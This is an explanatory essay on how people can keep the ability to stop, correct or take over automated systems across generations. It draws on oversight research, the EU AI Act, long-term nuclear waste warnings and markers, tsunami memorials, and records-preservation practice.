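# Keeping the ability to override automated systems over centuries

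## What it takes to override an automated system, and how time wears it away

An override is a person's power to stop, correct or take over an automated system while it runs. Examples include the emergency button on a factory robot, a pilot's ability to switch off the autopilot and fly the aircraft, and a doctor's authority to delete a wrong finding from an AI-drafted report. Designers add overrides because they expect the automation to eventually handle a situation badly.

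The people who install an override know why it is there and how to use it, but their successors may not, and some automated systems outlast everyone who built them. People who manage flood barriers, waterworks, nuclear waste and mines that need permanent treatment have long dealt with versions of this problem. AI raises the problem again, because lawmakers and developers rely on human oversight to catch the errors that technical safeguards miss.

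### Stopping, correcting and taking over

A person can be involved in an automated process without having an override. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A person who acts as a "gate" has to contribute something, such as an approval, before any decision comes out. A person who acts as a "switch" can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An override is a switch, and that is awkward for anything that has to last. If the person at a gate disappears, the process halts and somebody notices. If the person at a switch disappears, everything carries on as before, and nobody need find out until the day they want the switch. (Gates rot too, but differently: the signatures keep coming after the judgment behind them has gone.)

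Stopping an automated system, correcting it and taking over from it make very different demands on people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, discuss an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool by rewriting its report. A clinical lead stops it by suspending its use for the conditions it gets wrong. The scans keep arriving after that, so someone has to take over and read them without the tool's help.

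To stop an automated system, a person has to notice trouble and have a working control. To correct it, the person also has to know what the right output would have been. To take over from it, enough people to handle the workload must be able to do the whole job themselves, and they must know accurately what the system was doing at the moment of handover.

Sometimes a stop button is enough to override an automated system, since a robot arm at rest hurts nobody. But when the task cannot wait, people must also be able to carry it out without the system. A storm surge barrier such as the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam still has to close after someone switches off its computer. Other processes are too fast for people to stop or take over. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, which is over before a person could react. People can influence it only beforehand,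 by adjusting the thresholds that trigger it.

Oversight is meaningful when the people responsible for it have enough understanding, time, means and authority to change what the system does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and set four requirements for the overseer: the power to make a difference, knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option". Examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a working one in an organisation that ignores whoever presses it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

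### Five conditions

Sterz and colleagues' requirements describe one person at one moment. For someone to meet them in fifty or a hundred years, other people have to maintain five things in the meantime.

1. Reason: people know why someone might need to step in.
2. Records: people can find, read and trust documents that describe the system as it is now.
3. Skill: enough people can do the work, and can judge when to do it.
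4. Controls: the button, valve or command still has the effect that its label promises.
5. Authority: an organisation has the right to act and the money to do so.

An override fails if any one of them is lost. A crew with perfect manuals and a working control panel will not intervene if nobody remembers that the automation can go wrong, and a skilled operator with no right to interrupt production can only watch. Sterz and Gaube both include willingness, which is not listed separately here. It probably depends mostly on reason and authority, since people are readier to step in when they know what is at stake and do not expect to be punished.

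Small risks to each condition add up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the five conditions has a 98% chance of surviving any given decade, independently of the others, and that nobody renews any of them. The chance that all five survive is about 90% over one decade (0.98^5) but only about 36% over a century (0.98^50), so by then the override has probably stopped working.

If someone tests all five conditions every ten years and restores whatever has lapsed, the chance that the override works on any given day never falls below 0.98^5, about 90%, however many centuries pass. This is because a lapse now lasts ten years at most, where before it was permanent. Lapses are still just as common, so the chance of getting through the whole century without one remains 36%.

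The independence assumption leaves out shared causes of failure. One budget cut can end the training, the archive and the maintenance contract in the same year. If the five conditions always stood or fell together, the probability that all of them survive the unrenewed century would rise to 0.98^10, or about 82%. But any failure would remove all five at once, and perhaps nobody would remain who knew there was anything to restore.

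The conditions also depend on one another. People without the skill cannot make sense of technical records, and people who have forgotten the reason stop paying. Authority matters most, because an organisation with no money or mandate will not run the ten-yearly test. If authority, once lost, cannot be regained, and the other four conditions are renewed only while it lasts, the chance of a working override at the end of the century, just before the next test, drops from 90% to about 75% (0.98^14).

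The 2% loss also depends partly on how good the automation is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old observation, the "irony of automation", that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives one economic reason. In their model, an organisation decides how much human checking skill to pay for alongside an automated checker. With the most informative checker, it keeps no routine human practice and catches 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the least informative one. When the most informative checker first fails, the organisation catches 21.5% of errors, whereas it would have caught 75% if it had been using the least informative one. These figures come from a numerical example, not from measurements of a real workplace. The loss of skill in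 the model isn't due to carelessness, because the managers foresee it and accept it.

The ten-yearly repair in the illustration is also instant, whereas real retraining takes time. Gan and Gan calculate that if skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to add any skill, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout has to start with 1.372 units. Training that begins after the failure comes too late for decisions made before it takes effect.

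### Warnings and working knowledge

People may want to warn later generations to leave something alone, or to teach them how to run a system and when to step in. Markers for buried nuclear waste are the usual example of a warning. The message never changes, its readers need no training, and it succeeds if they do nothing. Operational knowledge, however, goes out of date whenever engineers replace a part, and people lose it if they do not use it.

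A waste repository can aim for passive safety, which doesn't depend on anyone being present or acting, but an override needs someone there to use it. A durable inscription might preserve the reason for an override, but it cannot keep operators' skills in practice. It could even do harm if operators a century later take it to mean that they should never touch anything.

Much operational understanding is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who set out the idea in books between 1958 and 1966, placed most knowledge somewhere on a scale from tacit to explicit. *Intergenerational transfer of engineering expertise* (Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from the Maeslant barrier. When engineers revisited its design many years after construction, they had all the calculations, but some of the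 underlying assumptions were unclear. The designers had relied on judgment that they never needed to spell out, and their successors reconstructed it with great effort.

More documentation might not have helped, because even complete records take skill to use. The archive was already so large that it was hard to navigate, and more than 25 years after the barrier was completed, the few remaining designers still guided people through it.

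### From four years to ten thousand

How much a handover has to pass on depends on how long a period it has to cover. The shortest period that matters is one person's time in a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026* that American workers had typically been with their employer for about four years. That figure counts only time served so far, so completed jobs last longer. Ordinary training can still cope with this turnover, because the person leaving can often brief the person arriving.

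A career lasts perhaps forty years, after which the people who remember building the system are gone. A replacement cycle, the time between redesigns of a system's parts, may be a few years for software and several decades for heavy engineering. Kamps and colleagues found that the hardest knowledge to hand on concerned tasks so rare that several careers pass between one instance and the next. Mentoring is difficult for such tasks because an apprentice can spend a whole working life beside a master without either of them doing the job.

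Dutch storm surge barriers have a designed life of 100 years, according to *Embedding functional performance in asset management of hydraulic structures*. That is two and a half 40-year careers, long enough for the responsible organisation to merge, change its purpose or close. Some designers of nuclear waste markers have planned for 10,000 years, which is 250 careers and roughly twice as long as writing has existed. A warning might conceivably last that long, but keeping a trained operator in place would take some 250 handovers without a break.

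### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union has put human override into its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
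- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

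Together, the two articles cover stopping and correcting fairly well, but neither requires that anyone still be able to do the task by hand once the system has stopped.

These duties do not apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For a privately run system that nobody redesigns, the exemption has no end date. The Omnibus also softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must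 support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The larger gap, as Gan and Gan point out, is that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent over time while AI does the routine work. Xie and Cullen (2025) argue more broadly in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that current regulations assume people have the capacity for oversight and offer no way of developing it. They propose education from school onwards but have not yet tested it.

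Some older industries set a minimum amount of recent practice. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan cite, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft to be flown.

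## Warnings meant to reach people centuries later

A warning can preserve only one of the five conditions that keep an override working, the reason for it, and even that depends on a chain of steps.

1. The warning survives, in stone, on paper or in people's memories.
2. The people who need it notice it in time.
3. They understand it.
4. They believe it.
5. They obey it, although they have some reason not to.

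A warning fails if any one step fails, however strong the others are. A granite pillar may stand for thousands of years and still not stop a company that wants the oil underneath it. Designers of warnings tend to imagine a reader who doesn't know about the danger but is willing to heed a warning, so they give obedience the least attention. Several of the real warnings below failed because people didn't obey them.

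### A relay, a priesthood and a cat

The best-known attempt to warn people in the distant future concerns buried nuclear waste. In 1980 the US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force to find ways to keep later generations from drilling or digging into a repository by mistake. In its final report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities...* (1984), the task force concluded that good communication could make such accidents much less likely, perhaps for thousands of years. It discussed permanent markers, widely distributed records and a universal symbol for buried biohazardous waste.

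Symbols and pictures can both fail as warnings. *How do we warn future generations to avoid our buried nuclear waste?* (Piesing, 2023) cites research suggesting that as little as 6% of the world's population recognises the radiation trefoil, which dates from the middle of the last century. *Speaking to the Future* (Distillations, 2022) points out that a cartoon strip of someone falling ill after touching the waste would seem to show the waste curing them if it were read in the opposite direction.

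Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in signs and symbols who advised the task force, thought that no message could be fail-safe over 10,000 years. He argued in *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982) that all languages and symbols drift until nobody can read them, so people would have to recode the warning repeatedly. He proposed a relay in which the signs at the site would address only the next three generations, in ordinary English and simple pictures. A second message would ask readers to renew the signs in about 250 years and pass on the same request.

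Covering 10,000 years this way takes about 40 renewals. If each had a 98% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of all 40 happening would be about 45%. Sebeok admitted that nothing would oblige later generations to cooperate. Partly to make them cooperate, he proposed an "atomic priesthood", a committee of physicists, radiation-sickness experts, linguists and others that would be independent of government and choose its own successors. He later told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that entrusting the job to the government was the worst option.

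Only the committee would know the truth, while an annual ritual and a legend, a "false trail", would keep everyone else away through superstition. The folklorists Sebeok consulted could think of no precedent except the curses on some pharaohs' tombs, which had not stopped the robbers.

A legend that hides the real reason for a warning might protect a place that people only have to avoid. It would be a poor way to preserve an override, because someone who must judge when to intervene needs to know the real reason.

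The idea of colour-changing cats came from a survey of twelve scholars in 1982 and 1983, though writers often credit it to the task force. *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Mraz, 2018) describes the survey. In their answer, *Living detectors and complementary signs* (1984), Fabbri and Bastide suggested breeding an animal whose skin would change colour near radiation. People would give it a name such as "ray cat" and surround it with proverbs and myths, so that everyone would know what the change meant.

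A ray cat would help people notice a hazard they cannot see, but every later step would depend on the myths. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, objects that detection was never the problem and that nobody knows how to create a myth on demand. Fabbri and Bastide also designed a radiation-powered siren to warn anyone who broke into a repository, but they doubted that intruders would understand such signals or accept them as a warning.

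### Two designs for one site in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant holds waste from American nuclear weapons production in a salt bed about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert. In 1991 Sandia National Laboratories asked thirteen experts, in two teams, to design markers that would warn people away from the site for 10,000 years and to estimate how likely the markers were to work. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports the results.

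Both teams started from four levels of message that the anthropologist David Givens, a member of Team B, had set out in 1982:

- Level I: something made by people is here.
- Level II: it is dangerous.
- Level III: what it is, and why, when, where, how and by whom it came to be there.
- Level IV: detailed records, maps, tables and diagrams.

The warnings have several levels so that a reader who can't follow one may still understand a simpler one. Team A added a level between III and IV and moved the full official record, now Level V, to archives elsewhere.

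A visitor to Team A's site would first meet huge, jagged banks of earth, shaped to feel threatening. Stone walls inside would carry warnings in about seven languages, with a blank space where a later generation could add its own. Rooms in the four corner banks would hold the detailed information and be exposed as the banks eroded. Team B thought the site should be functional rather than frightening. It proposed plain banks about nine metres high around a circle of inscribed granite monoliths, with small inscribed capsules in the soil for anyone who began to dig.

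To help the markers survive, both teams relied on size, duplication and materials too cheap to be worth stealing. Team B also wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, because people who drilled inside an exaggerated boundary and found nothing might stop trusting the rest of the message. It insisted on telling the truth for the same reason, which rules out Sebeok's false trail.

The experts then estimated how likely the markers were to last and, if the markers lasted, how likely intruders were to read them correctly. The table gives Team B's agreed figures for people drilling for water. The last column is the product of the two estimates.

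| Technology of the society | Years after closure | Markers still there | Drillers read them correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today's | 500 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| More advanced than today's | 10,000 | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Similar to today's | 500 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Similar to today's | 10,000 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Less advanced than today's | 500 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Less advanced than today's | 10,000 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

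These are informed guesses. Team A's six members separately estimated the chance that water drillers with today's technology would read the same design correctly after 10,000 years, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Sandia had asked how likely people were to act appropriately once they understood the message, but both teams declined to give an estimate. Team A considered its job done once people understood, since anyone who carried on would be doing so deliberately. Team B wrote that no message is guaranteed to deter a human being. The regulations allowed the teams to leave this estimate out, because they cover only accidental intrusion and assume that people who know about the waste will leave it alone. So even the 84% in the table doesn't account for a driller who reads the warning, believes it and decides that the water is worth the risk.

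The Environmental Protection Agency has since approved a system of 32 monoliths, each seven metres high, with 16 more around an information centre, according to Mraz. By 2018 officials were re-evaluating the plan, and some specialists thought such large monuments were out of proportion to the danger. According to Distillations, the final version was expected to reach the government in 2028.

### The case for leaving no mark

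Some experts think any marker would do more harm than good. Before the marker teams met, Sandia asked four other teams to imagine the societies that might one day live near the New Mexico site. Two of those teams advised against marking it, because markers would attract curious people.

Finland plans to leave no markers at Onkalo, its repository for spent nuclear fuel more than 400 metres under the island of Olkiluoto. Pasi Tuohimaa, a spokesman for Posiva, the organisation in charge, told Gaffney (2024), in *The thorny social problem of permanent nuclear waste storage*, that there would be no sign and that nobody would know the place was there. According to Distillations, the reasoning is that future people will probably know what radioactivity is and be able to recognise a waste site. If a collapse of civilisation has wiped out that knowledge, the survivors will have far bigger problems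 than opening the repository by mistake.

Rose also favours leaving sites unmarked, and compares warning signs to the seals on Tutankhamun's tomb, which he thinks virtually guaranteed that anyone who found it would open it. The tomb's history also supports leaving sites unmarked, because debris covered the entrance, people forgot where it was, and most of the contents stayed in place for more than 3,000 years. But Howard Carter found it in 1922 after years of looking, so obscurity didn't protect it from a determined searcher.

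The main argument for markers is that most intruders would be drilling for water, oil or gas, rather than looking for anything buried there, and would need to be told to stop. Team B made this point about the New Mexico site, which lies among working mines and oil wells. Mraz reports a prediction of 67 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, based on past drilling in the region, and 148 if the more recent pace continues. Two of Sandia's futures teams expected drilling for oil and gas to end within 500 years, which is also the period when markers have the best chance of working. Distillations adds that a large mine is hard to hide, and that a single accident could expose people to the waste.

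Marking a site may stop an unsuspecting driller, but it may also attract treasure hunters. Markers therefore make more sense in an oilfield than on a Finnish island of ancient bedrock, where there is much less reason to drill.

Silence is an option only because a repository's safety is passive. Nobody can use an override that everyone has forgotten.

### Warnings that people have had to act on

Nobody can test a marker over 10,000 years, but some warnings have already faced the danger they describe.

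For centuries, people in north-eastern Japan have put up stone tablets along the coast to warn of tsunamis. Some carry an instruction not to build below them. In the village of Aneyoshi, residents kept their houses above the stone, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped below it. Elsewhere, as Piesing recounts, many people ignored or forgot the stones, built in the danger zone and suffered terribly, although the stones had survived, often in plain sight. Those who knew the warning probably ignored it because living uphill puts a fishing family farther from its boats every day. Aneyoshi's stone went up only after a tsunami in 1933, so its warning had to last less than 80 years.

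On Simeulue, an island off Sumatra, people passed down a tsunami warning as a story. After a tsunami, which the islanders call a *smong*, struck in 1907, they told their children and grandchildren to run for the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. When the great earthquake of December 2004 came, 97 years later, the islanders ran. The waves arrived within minutes, yet only a handful of the island's tens of thousands of people died, while the same tsunami destroyed whole towns on the mainland. The story would have saved far fewer islanders if there had been no high ground close to the shore.

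Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tested how long people avoid danger when nobody has organised a warning. They studied seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, which runs through Prague. For 1,293 towns and villages, they measured how high above the nearest watercourse the founders had built. They compared places founded in the 25 years before each flood with those founded in the first and second 25 years after it. They used the part of today's Czech Republic outside the river's catchment as a control area.

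For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. Over the next 25 years they went back to building about as low as before, and this did not change significantly in the two generations after that. Fanta and colleagues think the memory faded as the eyewitnesses died. They conclude that information fades unless people repeat it about once a generation, and that accounts in chronicles did not affect where ordinary people built.

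However, new settlements also moved uphill in the control area, and by more than they did along the Vltava. Fanta and colleagues attribute this to floods across much of central Europe. That is plausible, but it leaves the study without an unflooded comparison, so something other than fear of floods may have contributed. In the Vltava region, post-flood settlements stood higher in later centuries than in earlier ones. This is a hint that people remembered the floods for longer, but it could also mean that later settlers were moving into hillier country.

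Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that people who founded settlements near the river may have known the danger and accepted it rather than forgotten it, because a river provides water every day and a great flood comes once in several generations. If so, the warning survived but people chose not to heed it, and more reminders might have made little difference.

Hooker Chemical filled Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, with chemical waste, and in 1953 sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. The deed stated that the ground contained chemical waste and that the board accepted the risk. The board knew this but needed land for a growing population, so it built a primary school there. Developers put up houses alongside. In 1978, after chemicals had seeped into basements, New York State declared a health emergency and began moving families out.

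That warning was in plain English, on the public record and only 25 years old. It reached the right people, but they had a reason to disregard it. The clause also protected Hooker from lawsuits, which may have made it easier to dismiss as legal routine. The warning then failed again because the families who bought the neighbouring houses had no part in the original sale, and many said nobody had warned them.

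### Why a repeated story may outlast a monument

People update the language of a story each time they retell it, and parents and grandparents do this within living memory. Sebeok's relay is meant to update signs in the same way, but only every 250 years, when nobody alive has seen the previous update. People also notice when a yearly ceremony doesn't happen, whereas knowledge of what a monument means can die out without anyone realising.

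The *smong* story also includes the signal to act, which is shaking ground and a retreating sea, so people do not have to be near a sign to be warned. Following the warning is easy, since a false alarm means only an unnecessary run uphill. Heeding a tsunami stone means giving up convenient land for life in return for protection that may never be needed. Some of the difference between Simeulue and the Japanese villages may therefore come from what each warning required of people, and not from how it reached them.

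Stories have weaknesses too. They change in the telling, and people can keep up a ritual long after they have forgotten its purpose. They also depend on trust between teller and listener, which can be missing when a story reaches people outside the community. Distillations recalls that Inuit oral tradition recorded where the ice trapped John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 and how his men died. The account survived among the Inuit for well over a century, but the British refused to believe it, and searchers did not find the two ships until 2014 and 2016.

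All these examples are from a biased sample. Aneyoshi and Simeulue became famous because a disaster proved their warnings right, and nobody counts the villages where a similar warning faded before it was needed. The bias probably exaggerates the success of stories more than that of stones, because a stone that everyone ignores remains as evidence of the failure, while a story that dies out usually leaves no trace. Fanta and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including settlements whether or not anyone there had remembered the floods. Their figure of 25 years is probably a better guide than Simeulue's 97 to how long caution lasts when nobody deliberately renews it.

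## Records that later generations can find and use

A story can preserve a reason and a signal to act, as the *smong* story did on Simeulue, but not a wiring diagram, a set of test results or a list of what lies in each tunnel. For those, people need records they can find, read and trust.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) is the fullest guide to keeping nuclear waste records that later generations can find and use. It is the final report of an initiative that the agency, part of the OECD, ran from 2011 to 2018 with waste companies, regulators, researchers and national archives from 14 countries.

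Earlier planners mostly wanted to frighten people away from the waste. The initiative aimed to stop people from digging into a repository by accident and to let later generations make informed decisions about it, including a decision to open it. The second aim makes the initiative's method relevant to overrides.

### Records, knowledge and memory

The initiative distinguished between records, knowledge and memory. Records are selected information stored on a medium with enough context and structure for later use. Knowledge is the insight and skill people gain by learning, including the ability to understand and use records. Memory is awareness of past events, people and places, and of what people knew at the time.

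People can lose one of these and keep the others. Drawings may survive in an archive after the last engineer who could interpret them has retired. Or a new engineer may be able to read any drawing but not know that these exist. The three terms roughly match records, skill and reason, which are three of the conditions for a working override.

Governments have paid far more attention to keeping records than to making sure people can understand and use them. The Nuclear Energy Agency compared 12 countries' rules on nuclear waste repositories as of February 2018. All 12 required some record-keeping, often to support licensing, but none had a rule about the knowledge needed to understand and use the records. The agency took this as a sign that such knowledge is hard to legislate for.

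### Why the toolbox has 35 tools

The initiative concluded that no single method would work over all timescales. It put together a "toolbox" of 35 mechanisms, most of them familiar, in nine groups. Each country can use the toolbox to build its own strategy.

| Approach | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated record sets and summary files | 2 | Key Information File, Set of Essential Records |
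| Memory institutions | 3 | Archives, libraries, museums |
| Markers | 5 | Surface markers, monuments |
| Time capsules | 3 | Small capsules buried near the repository |
| Culture, education and art | 8 | Local history societies, teaching |
| Knowledge management | 3 | Analysis of which knowledge is at risk |
| Oversight provisions | 3 | Monitoring, control of land use |
| International mechanisms | 6 | Shared inventories, common standards |
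| Regulatory framework | 2 | National regulations |

A good strategy mixes methods that differ in medium, content, location and timescale, and in who looks after them. Some methods, such as teaching, depend on each generation passing the information to the next, while others, such as a sealed time capsule, can reach distant generations directly. Each method should point to the others, so that someone who finds a booklet in a town library can learn which archive holds the technical records.

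Extra copies of a digital file give little protection if its format becomes unreadable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three archives each hold a copy, and each has a 30% chance of losing it over a century, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is about 97% (1 − 0.3^3). But if there is also a 20% chance that nobody can read the format by then, the chance of having a readable copy falls to about 78%. More copies in the same format could not raise it above 80%, but a paper version could.

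The real-world evidence for mixing methods is limited. The agency's main example is Japan's tsunami stones, which people heeded mainly where schools, storytelling and commemorations reminded them what the stones meant. This comparison between villages draws on press reports, and the villages that held commemorations may also have differed in other ways.

Some specialists doubt that people should preserve this information at all. One objection is that a forgotten repository would be safer, and another is that endless record-keeping would burden later generations. Stephan Hotzel, who chaired the initiative in its later years, responds in *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Agency's proceedings of a 2022 workshop. He argues that nobody can make people forget, that forgetting would not prevent accidental digging, and that later generations will have to live with the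 waste anyway.

The Hanford site in Washington State was founded in 1943 for the American atomic bomb project. Between 1945 and 1975, workers there buried radioactive waste in a place they considered remote, and left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention to it. People excavating for other purposes later came across it.

### A short file for everyone and a fuller set for experts

A repository is likely to generate more than 10,000 records over its lifetime. If its managers keep them all unsorted, the result may be what the Nuclear Energy Agency calls "keep everything, find nothing". The initiative therefore designed two smaller collections, one for the general public and one for specialists.

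The Key Information File is a document of about 40 pages for non-specialists. It covers where the repository is, what it contains, how it works, and how and why people decided to build it. It also directs readers to more detailed records. Town halls, libraries and international agencies would all hold copies, so losing a few would not matter much.

The Set of Essential Records consists of original technical documents, which selected archives would keep permanently. Staff choose them during the repository's working life, when the people who produced them can still explain what they mean. The initiative suggested making the choice by imagining three things that later readers might want to do:

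- assess the repository's safety for themselves, with their own methods;
- trace how and why earlier generations made their decisions;
- retrieve something from the repository, which might be the copper rather than the waste.

Redoing an assessment requires the original measurements and assumptions, not just the conclusions. But any selection of records may leave out a document that somebody eventually needs, so the agency recommends that people who can stand in for future readers, such as local residents, teachers and mining companies, review and test both collections.

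SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, tried out the selection method on its geological model in autumn 2022, according to its *Preservation of information*. The method broadly worked, but SKB found it would need more detail and some adaptation for each subject. In autumn 2025 the company began applying it to its repository for short-lived waste.

### Sweden's yellow booklet

Sweden and France were the first countries to write Key Information Files. The Swedish file covers a spent nuclear fuel repository at Forsmark, where SKB broke ground in January 2025, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Document to preserve Swedish repository information across generations* (2025). SKB expects to seal the repository towards the end of the century.

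Thomas Keating and Anna Storm of Linköping University spent three years on the file, consulting experts and the public, young and old. The result is a 42-page booklet with a yellow cover and three parts: a summary, critical information and instructions for the future (Linköping University, 2025). In *How to Communicate Over 100 Millenia?*, Keating compares the cover to an airline safety manual, because pictures can convey an idea before anyone reads the text. The cover also carries a coded message, which Keating and Storm hope will make people curious enough to reread the booklet and show it to others.

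The proposed SHIRE method ("SHare, Imagine, REnew") relies on future readers to pass the file on, update its wording, move it to new media when necessary, and work it into school lessons and stories. It includes a full revision every ten years.

The plan was to keep copies of the booklet in the Swedish National Archives and at the entrance to the repository. Another copy, on ceramic tablets, will go into an Austrian salt mine as part of Memory of Mankind, a private archive whose founder wants it to last for thousands of years. In March 2025 the booklet was available only in English, but translations into Swedish and other languages were planned.

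The ceramic copy could survive long neglect, but nobody can revise it. If the planned revisions happen every ten years, the tablets will be about seven editions out of date by the time Forsmark closes, unless someone adds newer ones. This matters little for the waste's location, which will not change.

Nobody has formal responsibility for the revisions. SKB helped pay for the research and is willing to contribute in some way, but it has declined that responsibility. It is also not supposed to exist after the repository is complete. The Swedish regulator has set clearer duties for general information about the repository. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the operator has to keep this information up to date until closure, archive it in at least two separate places, and plan how to hand it over. The regulator then takes charge of it. These rules were being revised at the time of the 2022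 workshop.

A nuclear memory programme can depend on one person. In The Conversation, Keating and Storm report that, more than once in recent years, one person's retirement from a nuclear organisation halted a whole memory programme or even caused its knowledge to be lost. They do not name the programmes, so it is hard to tell how much was permanently lost. If they are right, a deputy who already knew the work would have protected those programmes better than more durable paper. Keating and Storm recommend succession plans for retiring experts and long-term funding.

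France requires a first summary file when a repository enters its closure phase and a detailed one when surveillance begins. In 2022, Finland was close to opening its spent-fuel repository but had no plan for preserving knowledge after closure. Experts there told the historian Petri Paju that the task was important but that they had more urgent things to do.

The Swiss waste organisation Nagra has started a yearly magazine about its planned repository and intends to publish it for a century. A yearly publication gives each new group of staff a reason to learn the subject. The workshop in Belgium also concluded that preserving memory depends on communicating with people today as well as with those in the future. *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste* (Holtorf, 2026) describes a training day in June 2026 at which about 20 members of the agency's expert group used the Key Information File as their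 example.

### How records fail

People can lose a record physically, when the paper, film or disk no longer exists, or the record can still exist when nobody can find or understand it. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls the second kind of loss "epistemic loss".

Durable materials can delay physical loss. Archivists expect permanent paper to last 600 to 1,000 years, and the French nuclear waste agency Andra supported the development of a sapphire disk with an estimated life of up to a million years. The disk's developers still faced the questions of which languages to use and how later generations would interpret the contents. Digital files are easier to copy and search, but someone has to keep moving them to new formats and equipment.

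So far, decay seems to have been a minor cause of lost information. The initiative examined 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States where people had forgotten about the waste or lost the details, and combined the results with a survey of memory loss elsewhere. It found that technical failure and decay mattered least. More often, organisations had kept poor records, failed to update maps, run out of money or lost experienced staff. Some people had destroyed records on purpose, to avoid prosecution or out of shame.

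The landfill study included only places that had already lost information, so it cannot show how common such losses are. The initiative also focused on fairly recent cases, in which good paper had little time to rot. Decay may matter more over several centuries.

Records can also become unusable even though they still exist. One department may archive data that another department needs but cannot access. In a 2012 survey of people who dismantle nuclear plants, some respondents said that staff no longer knew how to retrieve archived information or had trouble interpreting old records.

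The operators of a radioactive waste facility in Hungary had to reassess its safety to extend its licence. They still had data from earlier investigations, but not the notes on how their predecessors had collected and processed it. They could not tell which figures the earlier assessments had used, so they had to repeat some of the sampling and measurements. The engineers who revisited the Maeslant barrier's design had a similar problem because the original designers had left assumptions unwritten.

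Sometimes nobody recorded the information that people later need. All 11 respondents to the 2012 survey gave examples of missing records. Some had no drawings of the plant as built, or of later changes. Others lacked records of past incidents that might have left contamination. One project spent more than a quarter of its time reconstructing a minimum of critical information, and its workers received extra radiation while repeating old surveys.

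The operators of those plants probably recorded what they needed to run them, but the people dismantling them had different questions. Designers of automated systems may leave a similar gap if they document how to run the automation but not how to do the job without it.

### What to record for an override

Revising a record every ten years may be enough for a closed repository, but an automated system's software could change several times in that period. The people in charge should therefore update the record whenever they change the system, and keep the record's earlier versions so that their successors can see what changed and why.

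The initiative recommends describing a repository without telling later generations what to do about it. An override record, however, has to include instructions, because an operator may have only minutes to act. It should also give the reason for each instruction, so that later operators can recognise when one no longer applies.

Imagine an automatic gate that closes a canal when the water outside reaches a certain level. The manual covers how to close the gate by hand. To judge when to do that, an operator also needs to know:

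- **Design assumptions.** The designers chose the level because the lowest houses flood half a metre above it, and they assumed that the gate would close within an hour. If someone builds a house lower down, or the motor slows with age, the gate may close too late even though the software is working as intended.
- **Known failures.** Ice has blocked the water gauge twice, and both times it went on showing a normal level. The record should cover near misses as well as accidents, and include attempted repairs that did not work.
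- **Conditions for stepping in.** The operator should take over if two gauges differ by more than 20 centimetres for ten minutes. The record should also make clear who has the authority to decide, what state to leave the gate in, and when to let the automation carry on.

Finally, the people in charge should test whether an outsider can follow the record. They give it to a competent engineer who has never worked on the gate, and offer no other help. The engineer has to find the current version, explain why the gate might need human control, notice a simulated fault, decide whether to step in, and close the gate on a simulator or during maintenance. Some trials should be false alarms, so nobody can pass by stepping in every time. Whenever the engineer has to ask a question, staff add the answer to the record. They then repeat the test with someone new, because the first engineer is no longer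 an outsider.

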